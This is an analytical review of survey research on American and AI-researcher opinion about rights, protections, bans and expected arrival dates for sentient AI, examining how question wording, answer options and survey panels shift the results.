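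It is hard to say how much of the change was due to persuasion, because every respondent read one of the texts and no control group answered the same questions twice without reading one. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that the texts leaned towards rights for AI and that respondents might have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. They consider this a small problem because the answers consistently moved in the same direction. That reasoning seems backwards, since respondents trying to please the researchers would also have moved consistently towards support.

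The differences between the texts are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. Reading about companies and rivers raised the average by 0.41 points, compared with 0.13 for reading about slaves, women and children. Answering twice would have affected both groups alike. So some opposition appears to come from the belief that only humans can have rights, and that opposition softens a little when people learn otherwise. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the survey, or whether a text arguing against AI rights would have moved people just as far the other way.

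Because the Mechanical Turk respondents were younger and more liberal than Americans overall, the team repeated the study with 164 Americans recruited by the survey company Qualtrics to match the population on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the rights in a similar order before the texts (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order) and a somewhat less similar order afterwards (0.66). This supports the ranking, but 164 people are too few to measure support for any one right precisely. The rankings also date from 2020, before most respondents could have had a fluent conversation with an AI.

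### Duties, protection and political rights

Dreksler and colleagues asked similar questions in May 2024, when AI systems were far more capable. Their question began "Assuming you were confident that an AI system had subjective experience", and respondents said whether such a system should have each of nine protections, rights and duties.

The survey covered 825 members of the public and 582 AI researchers. The researchers were recruited by email from people who had published in leading machine learning venues in 2022, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation said only that the topic concerned AI, so the sample probably does not overrepresent researchers with a special interest in machine consciousness. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered each item. The table combines "somewhat" and "strongly" responses and leaves out the ninth item,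 behaving with integrity, honesty and fairness, which also drew strong support from both groups.

| An AI with subjective experience should... | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% | 81% | 8% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% | 13% |
| Be cared for and protected like a pet | 55% | 24% | 48% | 28% |
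| Have computing rights, such as updates and energy | 49% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| Be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% | 33% | 43% | 37% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% | 57% | 19% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% | 49% |
| Have autonomy and not be under others' control | 33% | 51% | 29% | 57% |

Both groups supported giving such an AI duties much more strongly than giving it anything else. They mildly favoured protecting it, and more people opposed than supported giving it civil and political rights or autonomy.

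AI researchers and the public differed on computing rights, which the question illustrated with a right to updates and maintenance, access to energy and self-development. Dreksler and colleagues group these with civil rights and autonomy as the items with the least support. That is accurate for the researchers, but the public supported computing rights as much as legal protection and equal respect. This was the only one of the nine items on which the two groups differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. Members of the public may have thought of updates and electricity as the machine's equivalent of food and medicine, while AI researchers know what computing power costs and may be warier of a system with a claim to "self-development".

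The survey used a single item for "some civil and political rights", with freedom of expression, citizenship, entering into contracts and voting as examples, so the 36% who agreed may have had only one of these in mind. Lima and colleagues' respondents were much less opposed to free speech for AI (−0.39) than to a nationality (−0.81) or contracts (−0.86), which suggests that the examples differ a good deal in popularity. Their list did not include voting, so neither study separately measures support for an AI's right to vote.

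In Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 survey, 48% of respondents supported legal protection for an AI that they were to assume had experiences, compared with the 57.5% in AIMS who supported welfare standards. Most of the difference comes from the answer options. Dreksler and colleagues offered "neither agree nor disagree" and counted it, along with "I don't know", in the total, while AIMS has no middle option and excludes people with no opinion. Among the members of the public who took a side in the 2024 survey, 63% favoured legal protection and 43% favoured civil and political rights, which is close to the AIMS results for welfare standards and legal rights. The comparison is rough because nobody knows which way the undecided would have gone, but the two teams used different definitions and samples and still found similar levels of support and a similar drop between protection and rights.

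Nearly half of respondents agreed that an AI with subjective experience should be "respected and treated the same as other people", but only 36% agreed that it should have some of the civil and political rights that other people have. Some of those who agreed with equal treatment must have read the statement loosely, as meaning courtesy or decency.

### Polls that do not mention sentience

Support falls further when poll questions don't specify that the AI is sentient. Only 11% of voters in the Center Square poll favoured eventual legal rights or personhood for AI, compared with the 37.7% in AIMS who supported legal rights for sentient AI. In the AIMS supplement's question about AIs in general, 26.8% supported legal rights, so removing the word "sentient" accounts for about 11 points of the difference.

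The other 16 points or so could have several causes. In The Center Square's question, the alternative to rights was an appealing promise of human control, whereas AIMS respondents could agree with legal rights without giving anything up. The Center Square's voters were also polled three years later, when they had seen much more of AI's capabilities and of the alarm about it. Sympathy may really have fallen, but the two questions are too different to establish that.

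Many people choose a middle option when pollsters offer one. Among people who use AI for emotional support, Verasight found that 38% chose limited rights and 8% chose human-like rights, which is close to the Center Square's 11%. Verasight's respondents are probably warmer towards AI than most people, yet even they rarely chose human-like rights. If the Center Square had offered voters a similar middle option, some of the 77% who called AI a tool would probably have chosen it.

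### Why people might protect an AI and refuse it a vote

None of these researchers asked respondents for their reasons, so any explanation has to be inferred from the pattern of answers. The best explanation is that people want to stay in control. Protection limits what humans may do to an AI, but humans still make and enforce the rules. Autonomy or political rights would let the AI pursue its own interests, perhaps at odds with those of humans. This would account for the low support for autonomy, the reluctance to condemn reprogramming, and the reaction to giving up the off switch. It also fits Dreksler and colleagues' survey, in which 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14% disagreed. On this explanation, subjective experience gives many people a reason both to protect an AI and to deny it power.

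Some people may support protecting AIs for reasons that have little to do with the AIs' own interests. Lima and colleagues took their right against cruelty from the legal scholar Kate Darling, who adapted an argument from Immanuel Kant's view of cruelty to animals. She proposed protecting social robots from abuse because people who are cruel to robots may become cruel to one another. Someone who accepts this argument can support a law against tormenting robots while believing that robots feel nothing, but the argument gives no reason to let robots vote. It could explain the views of some of the 60.7% who say that torturing AIs is wrong even when the statement does not describe them as sentient.

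Respondents may also think that voting requires abilities that being protected does not. Children and animals have legal protection from cruelty but cannot vote, and few people see a contradiction in that. The comparison fits AI less well because societies also excuse children and animals from adult responsibilities. The public seems to want an AI with subjective experience to have similar protections but also adult responsibilities, since 77% would hold it accountable for its actions.

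People may not have thought through what accountability would involve. For a court to hold an AI liable, someone would have to be able to sue it, and it would need assets to pay with. Yet the right to sue and be sued and the right to hold assets were among the least popular in Lima and colleagues' study. Their respondents were not assuming that the AI had experiences, and a clearer question might have asked about suing and being sued separately. Still, many people who call for accountability may mean that someone should switch off or repair an AI that causes harm, or that its maker should pay. A survey could test this by asking what should happen to a sentient AI that breaks the law, with a trial as one of the possible answers.

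## Support for banning sentient AI

In every main wave of AIMS, more than 57% of Americans with an opinion have supported a global ban on developing AI sentience. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support in May 2024, when 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. Much of the gap comes from how the two teams counted answers and whom they asked. The rest probably comes from the wording, particularly whether the statement mentions governments.

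### Ban support in AIMS

The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with a ban, excluding those with no opinion. The figures cover only machines, because AIMS has separate statements on banning robot–human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans.

| AIMS survey | Fieldwork | Support a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November–December 2021 | 57.7% |
| 2023, main wave | April–May 2023 | 61.5% |
| 2023, supplement | May–July 2023 | 69.5% |
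| 2024, Ipsos sample | November–December 2024 | 66% |
| 2024, Prolific sample | November–December 2024 | 57% |

The 2021 result was more than twice the 24.4% that the median Metaculus forecaster expected. Support then rose by 3.8 points by the 2023 main wave. That increase was significant as a single test (p = 0.046) but not after correction for multiple comparisons. Under the standard version of that correction, a p-value of 0.046 passes only if at least 86 of the 93 comparisons have p-values about that small or smaller.

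The rise of about eight points from 2021 to 2024 is more convincing, because the margin of error on the difference is under five points even if 15% of each sample had no opinion. The 2021 sample needed heavy weighting, which could explain part of the rise but probably not all of it.

The supplement should stay out of the trend. Its figure is eight points above the main wave's, although the two surveys were only weeks apart, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap is about as large as the change in support over three years. Respondents to the supplement also answered questions about catastrophic risks, safety and regulation, which may have made them more cautious. The news may also have mattered, because hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a public warning about extinction from AI at the end of May 2023.

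### Why Dreksler and colleagues found less support

In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public supported a ban less than any other restriction they were asked about. Each respondent rated a random seven of fourteen statements, so about 383 members of the public and 264 AI researchers rated each one. The fourth column shows recalculated results that exclude respondents who chose "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know".

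| On AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Public: agree, of those who took a side | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | 43% | 15% | 66% |
| Governments should discourage it | 41% | 27% | 60% | 24% | 55% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 17% | 80% | 41% | 40% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 31% | 57% | 17% | 59% |
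| Developers should actively try to avoid building it | 44% | 26% | 63% | 27% | 52% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 27% | 46% | 37% | 41% | 33% |

The 2024 figures from the two surveys are 66% and 31%, or 35 points apart. The data can be used to test whether differences in the answer options or the samples explain the gap.

Leaving out undecided people, as AIMS does, raises support for a ban in Dreksler and colleagues' survey from 31% to 43%.

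Differences between the samples explain some of the remaining gap. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that support for a ban was nine points lower on Prolific, the platform Dreksler and colleagues used, than in their usual Ipsos sample. The fairest comparison is therefore 57% against 43%, a gap of about 14 points. The margin of error on that gap is six or seven points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

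The answer options can't easily explain those 14 points. Even if every member of the public who chose "neither agree nor disagree" in Dreksler and colleagues' survey had supported a ban when pushed to choose, support would have been 56% of those with an opinion, just short of the AIMS figure on the same platform. It is unlikely that they all leaned the same way.

The remaining possible explanation is the wording, though neither team tested its effect directly by giving different versions to random halves of its sample. AIMS respondents judged a global ban on developing AI sentience. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should ban the "development and deployment" of AI with subjective experience, which by their definition could include a machine that sees but never suffers. People may see less reason to ban such a machine. Their respondents could also express unease by agreeing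 with milder statements about regulation or safeguards, so they may have felt less need to endorse a ban.

The most telling comparison in the table is between governments banning sentient AI and developers never building it. The outcomes would be much the same, yet among people who took a side, support was 43% for the ban and 57% for developers never building it. The second figure matches the AIMS result on Prolific. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that many Americans would like sentient AI not to exist and don't want a government to forbid it. The phrase "global ban" doesn't specify who would do the banning, so AIMS may measure that wish without much of the distrust of government.

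Dreksler and colleagues contrast their results with AIMS and note that neither banning nor discouraging these systems had majority support, which is true of respondents as a whole. Among those who took a side, though, clear majorities wanted governments to discourage such systems and developers to avoid them, so the two surveys' results differ less than they first appear to.

By contrast, two-thirds of the AI researchers surveyed opposed a government ban, and more of them agreed than disagreed that developers should actively try to build AI with subjective experience. They may know more about what a ban would involve, but they also work in the field it would restrict, and the survey can't show which of these influences their views more.

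### Fear for humans or care for the AI?

People could support a ban on sentient AI to protect humans or to protect the AI itself. Neither survey asked respondents for their reasons, but the evidence points mostly to fear for humans.

In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, researchers were less likely than the public to think that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous (46% against 59%), and much less likely to support a ban. But they were more likely to say that AI with subjective experience should have legal protection from harm (57% against 48%). If people wanted a ban mainly out of concern for the AI, one would expect researchers to support it at least as much as the public does. The comparison is at best weak evidence about motives, since researchers differ from the public in many other ways.

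A better test would compare the same person's ratings of the danger statement and the ban statement. Each respondent saw half of the statements, so only about 180 members of the public would have rated both. That is enough to detect a strong link between the two ratings but not a weak one.

Pauketat and colleagues class caution about developing sentient AI as a form of moral consideration, alongside support for treating sentient AI well. But the AIMS survey has indices for both caution and moral consideration, and in the 2021 data the two were mostly unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are cautious for the AI's sake.

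In the 2024 comparison of samples, the Ipsos sample scored higher than the Prolific sample on caution (4.82 against 4.51) and perceived threat (4.72 against 4.47), but also on moral concern (2.94 against 2.51), so the averages alone favour neither explanation.

Pauketat and colleagues then estimated how much of each gap came from differences between the samples in traits such as age, politics and exposure to stories and information about AI. People with more exposure to such stories and information were less cautious and saw less threat, but had more moral concern for sentient AI and more support for treating it well. But people who reported more direct experiences with AI, such as a conversation with one, tended to score higher on both threat and sympathy, and differed little in caution.

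*Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 AIMS data to study support for regulating advanced AI more broadly. People who perceived more risk from AI or trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies and AI technology were less likely to support restrictions. This fits the gap in support between a government ban and a decision by developers not to build sentient AI, since someone who wants no sentient AI but distrusts the government might agree only with the second. Few Americans seem likely to leave the decision to companies out of trust, as only 23% trusted AI companies in the 2023 data that Pauketat and colleagues summarised. The 2025 paper covered perceived risk and trust, so it can't show how much sympathy for AI adds to support for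 restrictions.

Dreksler and colleagues came closest to isolating concern for the AI in an experiment elsewhere in their survey. Respondents imagined that it was 2034, that they worked at a tech company, and that they had come to believe its largest AI model might have subjective experience. They then said whether they supported or opposed the project. The survey randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

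- One version gave no further information.
- Another added that the company had no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences for the AI less likely.
- The last said that the company did have them.

The experiment varies only how the AI is likely to fare. If people oppose such projects out of concern for the AI, support should be lowest when it has no safeguards and highest when it has them. If they oppose them out of fear for humans, the safeguards should make little difference, because an AI that feels no pain could still be dangerous. The design is imperfect, since respondents may take a lack of safeguards as a sign that the company is reckless in general. Even with this experiment, Dreksler and colleagues conclude that their findings cannot definitively separate concern about harm to humans from concern about harm to AI.

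Their most popular proposal has the same ambiguity. Most of the public (85%) agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now against the risks and harms of AI with subjective experience, but the wording left unclear whom the safeguards were meant to protect.

### The welfare case for a moratorium

Some people want a ban for the AI's sake. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the best-known argument for this in *Artificial Suffering* (2021). He called for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

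Metzinger starts from the premise that suffering matters whatever the sufferer is made of. Nobody yet has a theory of consciousness good enough to say which machines would suffer, so developers could create suffering without intending or noticing it. Because software is easy to copy, a company could repeat such a mistake on thousands of computers within a day, and Metzinger warns of an "explosion" of negative experience. A machine that is never built loses nothing, so he thinks it better to wait until people understand what they would be creating. The ban's end date is provisional, and he would lift the ban early or extend it as the evidence changed.

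The argument depends heavily on the view that preventing suffering matters more than creating good lives. Someone who thinks happy AI lives would be valuable could reply that a ban prevents those too, and that it would be better to learn how to make AI lives go well. That research might require the experiments Metzinger wants to stop, although he expects that some of the groundwork can be done without them.

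A ban also faces practical objections. Banning work that "knowingly risks" consciousness requires agreement about which work does, and there is none. A strict reading could cover much of today's research on large models, while a loose one might stop nobody, because every developer could claim to see no risk. Members of the public put the chance that humans could tell if an AI had subjective experience at a median of 60%, which is a weak basis for enforcing a law. A global ban would also require countries that compete over AI to trust one another, and if only some observed it, research could move to places with less concern for the AI.

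Other critics think concern for AI welfare is a mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, called research on it "premature, and frankly dangerous", in a remark quoted by Dreksler and colleagues. But he also opposes companies building machines that seem conscious, because he worries about what people will believe about them and demand on their behalf. So people can agree that companies should avoid building such machines while disagreeing about whether the machines' interests count.

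### Supporting both a ban and protections

In the 2023 main wave, 61.5% of people with an opinion supported a ban on sentient AI, and 76.4% said torturing sentient AIs is wrong. If 15% had no opinion on each statement, at least 17% of the whole sample agreed with both. The true figure is probably much higher. If the two views were unrelated, about 47% of people with an opinion on both statements would agree with both.

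People can consistently support both a ban on sentient AI and protections for it, since whether to create a being is a separate question from how to treat it once it exists. They might prefer a ban but want welfare standards in case it fails. Similarly, someone can want to outlaw the breeding of dogs that struggle to breathe and still want good care for those already born.

Protections leave humans in control, so people who support a ban out of fear can agree with them too.

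If companies could show that a sentient AI was safe for humans, people who wanted a ban out of fear would have less reason to keep it, while those who wanted it for the AI's sake would still want to know whether the AI was suffering. The 66% support for a ban in AIMS includes both groups, so it doesn't show how much support would remain.

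## When the public and AI researchers expect sentient AI

Americans' estimates of when AI will be sentient differ by decades, mostly because researchers asked the question in different ways. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median answer was five years, or 2028. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues asked the public for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of having subjective experience, and the median answer was 2050. Other members of the public were asked how likely AI was to have subjective experience by 2100, and they put the chance at 60%.

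### A single guess in years

The AIMS survey asked respondents to guess how many years it would take for robots or AIs to become sentient. They could enter a number of years or a code for "already" or "never". Anthis and colleagues report that in the 2023 main wave, 20.0% answered "already", 10.0% answered "never", and the other 70% gave a number. A similar share to those answering "already", 18.8%, said yes in the same wave when asked directly whether any current AI is sentient.

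To calculate the median, the researchers counted "already" as zero years and left out "never". The five-year median therefore covers 90% of the sample, and more than a fifth of those people thought that sentient AI already existed. At least half of the 90%, or 45% of the whole sample, must have answered five years or more. They make up at least 64% of the people who gave a future date (45 out of 70), so "Americans expect sentient AI in five years" makes the typical date in that group sound sooner than it was.

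Still, in every group that Anthis and colleagues charted for 2023, more than a quarter of respondents said that sentient AI already existed or would exist within a year.

The 2023 supplement gives reason to doubt that respondents had a definite timeline in mind. It included the same kind of question about three other milestones, and the median answers, again excluding "never" responses, were two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it is odd to expect it three years before human-level AI. Many respondents were probably reacting to unfamiliar terms.

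### Did the expected date move closer?

The median forecast in 2021 was very likely that sentient AI would arrive in ten years. Pauketat and colleagues give that figure in their report on the 2023 wave, along with a median of five years for 2023, although the same passage describes the drop as a shortening "by 3 years". Anthis and colleagues give the 2021 median as five years in their introduction, but this contradicts their finding that the median had changed significantly by 2023, when it was five years. In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues wrote that, excluding those who thought it impossible, most people expected sentient AI within 20 years, which fits either figure.

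It is less clear that opinion changed. In 2021 respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", and in 2023 the researchers swapped the two codes. Someone in 2021 who believed that sentient AI already existed might well have typed 0, meaning zero years from now, and the researchers would have recorded "never" and left that person out of the median. In 2023 a 0 counted as zero years, even if a sceptic typed it to mean "no chance". Both mistakes would make the 2023 median shorter relative to the 2021 median, so the swap could have produced some of the fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

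Answers to the direct question support this explanation. The share saying yes barely moved between the waves, from 18.1% to 18.8%, while the share answering "already" on the years question changed significantly. A real change in belief should have appeared in both. Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the trend. The researchers' own analyses also differ on the fall in the median, which Pauketat and colleagues found was not statistically significant, while the later paper gives a p-value below 0.001.

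The question about the next 100 years is better evidence that expectations rose, because it had no codes that could be confused. On average, respondents in 2023 put the likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years at 64.1%, significantly higher than in 2021.

The share of people who think AI could ever be sentient has hardly changed. It was 34.8% in 2021, 38.2% in 2023 and 35% in the 2024 Ipsos sample. In that sample, another 25% said it was impossible and 40% were not sure. In their report on the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues write that the public expects sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence "within 2–5 years". That range summarises several questions from across the AIMS series, so it is not the 2024 median for sentient AI.

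### Forecasts as probabilities

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed people about AI with subjective experience and randomly assigned each respondent one of two question formats. In the fixed-date format, respondents gave the probabilities that such a system existed in 2024 and that one would exist in 2034 and in 2100. In the fixed-probability format, they named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Everyone then gave the probability that such a system would never exist. The table shows the median answers and the range covering the middle half of each group.

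| Question | Public: median | Public: middle half | Researchers: median | Researchers: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it exists in 2024 | 5% | 0–25% | 1% | 0–10% |
| Chance that it exists in 2034 | 30% | 6.5–60% | 25% | 5–60% |
| Chance that it exists in 2100 | 60% | 24–95% | 70% | 30–95% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2027–2046 | 2030 | 2027–2050 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2034–2100 | 2050 | 2034–2100 |
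| Year with a 90% chance | 2075 | 2040–2150 | 2100 | 2050–2175 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 25% | 3–70% | 10% | 1–50% |

The typical AI researcher and the typical member of the public gave similar forecasts, but forecasts varied widely within each group. A quarter of the public put the chance of sentient AI by 2100 at 24% or less, and another quarter put it at 95% or more. Neither group was very confident in its forecasts, with median confidence ratings of 52 out of 100 for the public and 51 for the researchers.

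To compare the groups across both formats, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and found the year at which it reached 50%. These years did not differ significantly between the public and the researchers, but the public gave significantly more weight to "never".

Members of the public were also more likely than researchers to think that AI might already have subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human, and the answers may help explain why public opinion is divided. Among the public, 68% thought it would need subjective experience to work as a therapist and 61% to act as a fair judge, compared with 43% and 33% of researchers. Someone who holds this view might see a chatbot comforting people and conclude that it has feelings, or might conclude that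 no machine will ever do the job properly. The survey can't show whether people reasoned in either way, but both kinds of reasoning would spread out the public's forecasts.

### Why the formats give different dates

The public's answers in the two formats conflict most about the distant future. People who gave probabilities put the chance of sentient AI by 2100 at 60%, but people who gave years expected the chance to reach 90% by 2075.

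The fixed-probability format had no "never" option. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience cannot name a year by which the probability reaches 90%, but the form still required one. Sceptics could enter a very distant year, but the researchers excluded answers of 9999 or later, which may have removed some of the strongest doubters. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the lack of a "never" option may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

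The fixed-date answers fit much better with what people said about "never". On average, the public gave a 57.6% chance of sentient AI by 2100 and a 37.1% chance of it never happening, which leaves about 5% for some time after 2100. Researchers gave averages of 61.1% and 28.7%, leaving about 10%. The fixed-date figures are therefore more reliable for the long run.

The formats conflict less about the 50% point, and the fitted curves showed no significant difference between them there. One possible reason is that people who have to name a year answer as if sentient AI were certain to arrive eventually. Take a person who holds the public's median views, with a 30% chance by 2034, 60% by 2100 and a 25% chance of never, and suppose that the probability rises steadily between those dates. It reaches 50% in

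$$2034+\frac{50-30}{60-30}\times 66=2078$$

If the person ignores the possibility of "never", the halfway point comes when half of the remaining 75% has accumulated, at 37.5%:

$$2034+\frac{37.5-30}{60-30}\times 66\approx 2050$$

The match with the median answer of 2050 is partly luck, because no one respondent necessarily holds all the median views. The same reasoning would put the 90% answer after 2100, much later than the public's answer of 2075. Perhaps people just named three round years at intervals that felt reasonable.

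Leaving out "never" shortens the AIMS median in a similar way. Suppose that nine people are asked how many years it will be until AI is sentient, and that they answer:

already, already, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, never, never

The median of all nine answers is the fifth, ten years. Leaving out the two people who said "never" halves the median to five years, the fourth of the seven remaining answers. Also leaving out the two who said "already" would bring it back to ten.

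The effect is smaller in the real AIMS data because only 10% answered "never". Leaving them out makes the reported median the answer 45% of the way through the full sample instead of 50%. The requirement to give a number probably matters more. When the same respondents were asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% said yes, 38.0% were not sure and 23.8% said no. The years question had no "not sure" option, so unsure respondents had to give a number. At least 13.8% of the sample said that AI could never be sentient but then either gave a date or said that it already was, since only 10.0% typed the code for "never".

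The 100-year question shows the same inconsistency. If everyone who thought sentient AI impossible had given it a likelihood of zero, the rest would have had to average 84% to produce the overall average of 64.1%. That is hard to believe when half of the rest were not sure it was possible. Many people who called sentient AI impossible must still have given it a fair chance. Pauketat and colleagues noticed this pattern in 2021, when answers to the yes-or-no question suggested much more uncertainty than answers to the questions about years and likelihood.

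A single guess is also ambiguous, because some people may name the date they think most likely while others name the earliest date that seems plausible. The median estimate among the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey was a 30% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034. Someone with that estimate thinks such a system probably won't exist by then, but might still answer "ten years" when pressed for one number.

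The two surveys' definitions can't explain why the median date in AIMS was 22 years earlier. Sentience is narrower than subjective experience, so it should arrive no earlier. Many people may have ignored the AIMS definition and taken "sentient" to mean something like "clever" or "aware". The samples may also account for some of the gap, because Prolific respondents are less likely than Ipsos respondents to believe that sentient AI already exists.

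When the two teams asked for probabilities over a long period, their results were much closer. The average AIMS respondent gave sentient AI a 64.1% chance within a century, and the average member of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave AI with subjective experience a 57.6% chance by 2100. All of these forecasts date from 2023 and 2024, and expectations may have changed since.

### What people think others expect

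Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents to guess the median forecasts of the US public and of AI researchers, using the same format as for their own forecasts. The table compares the median guesses with the actual medians.

| Forecast being guessed | Researchers' guess | Public's guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: chance by 2034 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| The public: chance by 2034 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
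| AI researchers: year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2035 | 2050 |
| The public: year with a 50% chance | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 |

In the fixed-date format, both groups overestimated the chance that other people, including members of their own group, gave to AI having subjective experience. AI researchers thought their colleagues would put the chance by 2034 at 50%, twice what their colleagues actually said.

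Both groups estimated their own group's forecast almost exactly when they had to name a year, but this may not show much insight. Respondents may have chosen 2050 as their own forecast because it is a round number, then assumed that people like them would do the same. In the fixed-date format, 50% is just as natural an answer for someone who has no idea what others think, but it happened to be wrong.

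In the fixed-probability format, each group expected the other to name an earlier date than it did. The public thought AI researchers would say 2035, 15 years before the date they gave. News coverage may be one source of that impression, because a researcher who thinks AI may soon be conscious makes a better story than one who expects it to take decades.

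## How question wording and samples change the results

Changing the format of a forecasting question can move the expected arrival of sentient AI by decades. AIMS results on how people should treat such AI can also shift by five to ten points depending on the survey panel, the surrounding questions or the way undecided people are counted. Support for several AIMS statements lies between 45% and 58%, so a shift of that size can determine whether they are reported as having majority support.

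### Ipsos and Prolific respondents

In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 Americans from their usual Ipsos panels and 1,510 from Prolific. They weighted both samples to the census and found statistically significant differences on 82% of the items. Many of those differences may be small, because in samples this large a gap of about four points is significant when opinion is evenly split. The table shows some of the larger differences. Only the figures for the ban are weighted.

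| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a global ban on developing AI sentience | 66% | 57% |
| Say that some current AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
| Say that no current AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Think AI could ever be sentient | 35% | 41% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have no religion, or are agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |

Prolific respondents were more open to the possibility that AI could one day be sentient, but less inclined to think it already is. They also had much more contact with AI and leaned more liberal. Only 6% reported an income of $100,000 or more, compared with well over a third of Americans in the census estimates.

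It would be convenient if these traits explained the different attitudes, because researchers could then correct for them. Pauketat and colleagues tested this with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that economists often use to study pay gaps. It estimates how strongly each trait predicts a score, multiplies that estimate by the difference between the two samples on the trait, and adds up the results:

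$$\bar{Y}_I-\bar{Y}_P=\sum_k b_k\left(\bar{X}_{I,k}-\bar{X}_{P,k}\right)+u$$

Here $\bar{Y}_I$ and $\bar{Y}_P$ are the average scores of the Ipsos and Prolific samples, $\bar{X}_{I,k}$ and $\bar{X}_{P,k}$ are their averages on trait $k$, $b_k$ is how strongly that trait is linked to the score, and $u$ is whatever the traits don't explain.

The measured traits explained almost none of the difference between the Ipsos and Prolific samples. On moral concern for AI, they accounted for 4.3% of the 0.43-point gap, or about 0.02 points. On the treatment of sentient AI, Ipsos respondents averaged 3.98 and Prolific respondents 3.79, a gap of 0.19 points. Based on the traits, the Prolific sample should have scored about 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos sample, because its respondents had more exposure to AI and were more liberal, and both traits tend to go with more sympathy for AI. Adjusting the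 Prolific sample to match the Ipsos one on these traits would therefore widen the gap to about 0.42 points.

Pauketat and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the two panels use survey scales differently. Ipsos respondents scored higher on all six indices the researchers compared, including both moral concern and perceived threat. Scoring higher on both is odd because, in the 2023 supplement, people who saw AI as more threatening tended to show less concern for how people treat it. The pattern would make sense if Ipsos respondents were more inclined to agree with statements and choose high numbers. Prolific caters mainly to academic researchers, and its members may read questions more carefully.

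If it is right, the Ipsos figures are not the more accurate ones. Pauketat and colleagues treat them as the standard because the Ipsos sample matches the census on more traits, which is a reasonable default. But both samples consist of volunteers, so comparing them can't show which is closer to the truth. That would require putting the same questions to a probability sample, such as the panel surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

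It is safest to compare only results from the same source. Support for a ban rose eight points in the Ipsos samples alone, but comparing the Ipsos figure for 2021 (58%) with the Prolific figure for 2024 (57%) would suggest that opinion had barely changed. Survey experiments are less exposed to this problem because every group comes from the same panel. However, Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades Prolific users might persuade the general public less, since Prolific has unusually many non-religious people and vegetarians.

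### The surrounding questions

The main AIMS survey presents its statements in a moral context, while the 2023 supplement was mostly about risk and safety. Pauketat and colleagues reused some statements in the supplement partly to see how the change of context would affect answers. They also removed the word "sentient" from most of the reused statements, so the effects of context and wording are hard to separate.

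The statement on banning AI sentience is a cleaner test of the setting's effect because it is one of several whose wording stayed the same, and support for it was still eight points higher in the supplement. The setting may therefore also have contributed to the 11-point gap between support for legal rights for sentient AIs (37.7%) and for AIs in general (26.8%), although the word "sentient" probably explains much of it. Respondents who had been thinking about extinction were probably less willing to support rights for AIs.

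### Agreeing with whatever comes up

AIMS has some evidence on whether framing changes answers, though it comes from a question about AI development in general. In March 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest AI systems. The AIMS supplement included two versions of a YouGov question about the idea. One began with the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and the other with its critics' argument that AI research could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Both then asked whether respondents would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Anthis and colleagues report 69.1% support for a pause in the version with the warning and 65.9% in the version with the critics' argument.

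Support for a pause held up when the introduction was slanted against it, which is reassuring about framing. The comparison is little help in detecting acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what is asked, because both versions ask for support for the same pause, and someone who agrees with everything would support it in either version.

A proper test pairs a statement with its reverse. The supplement did this with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". Nobody can sincerely agree with both. If 70% agreed with the first and 45% with the second, the total would be 115%, so at least 15% of respondents must have contradicted themselves.

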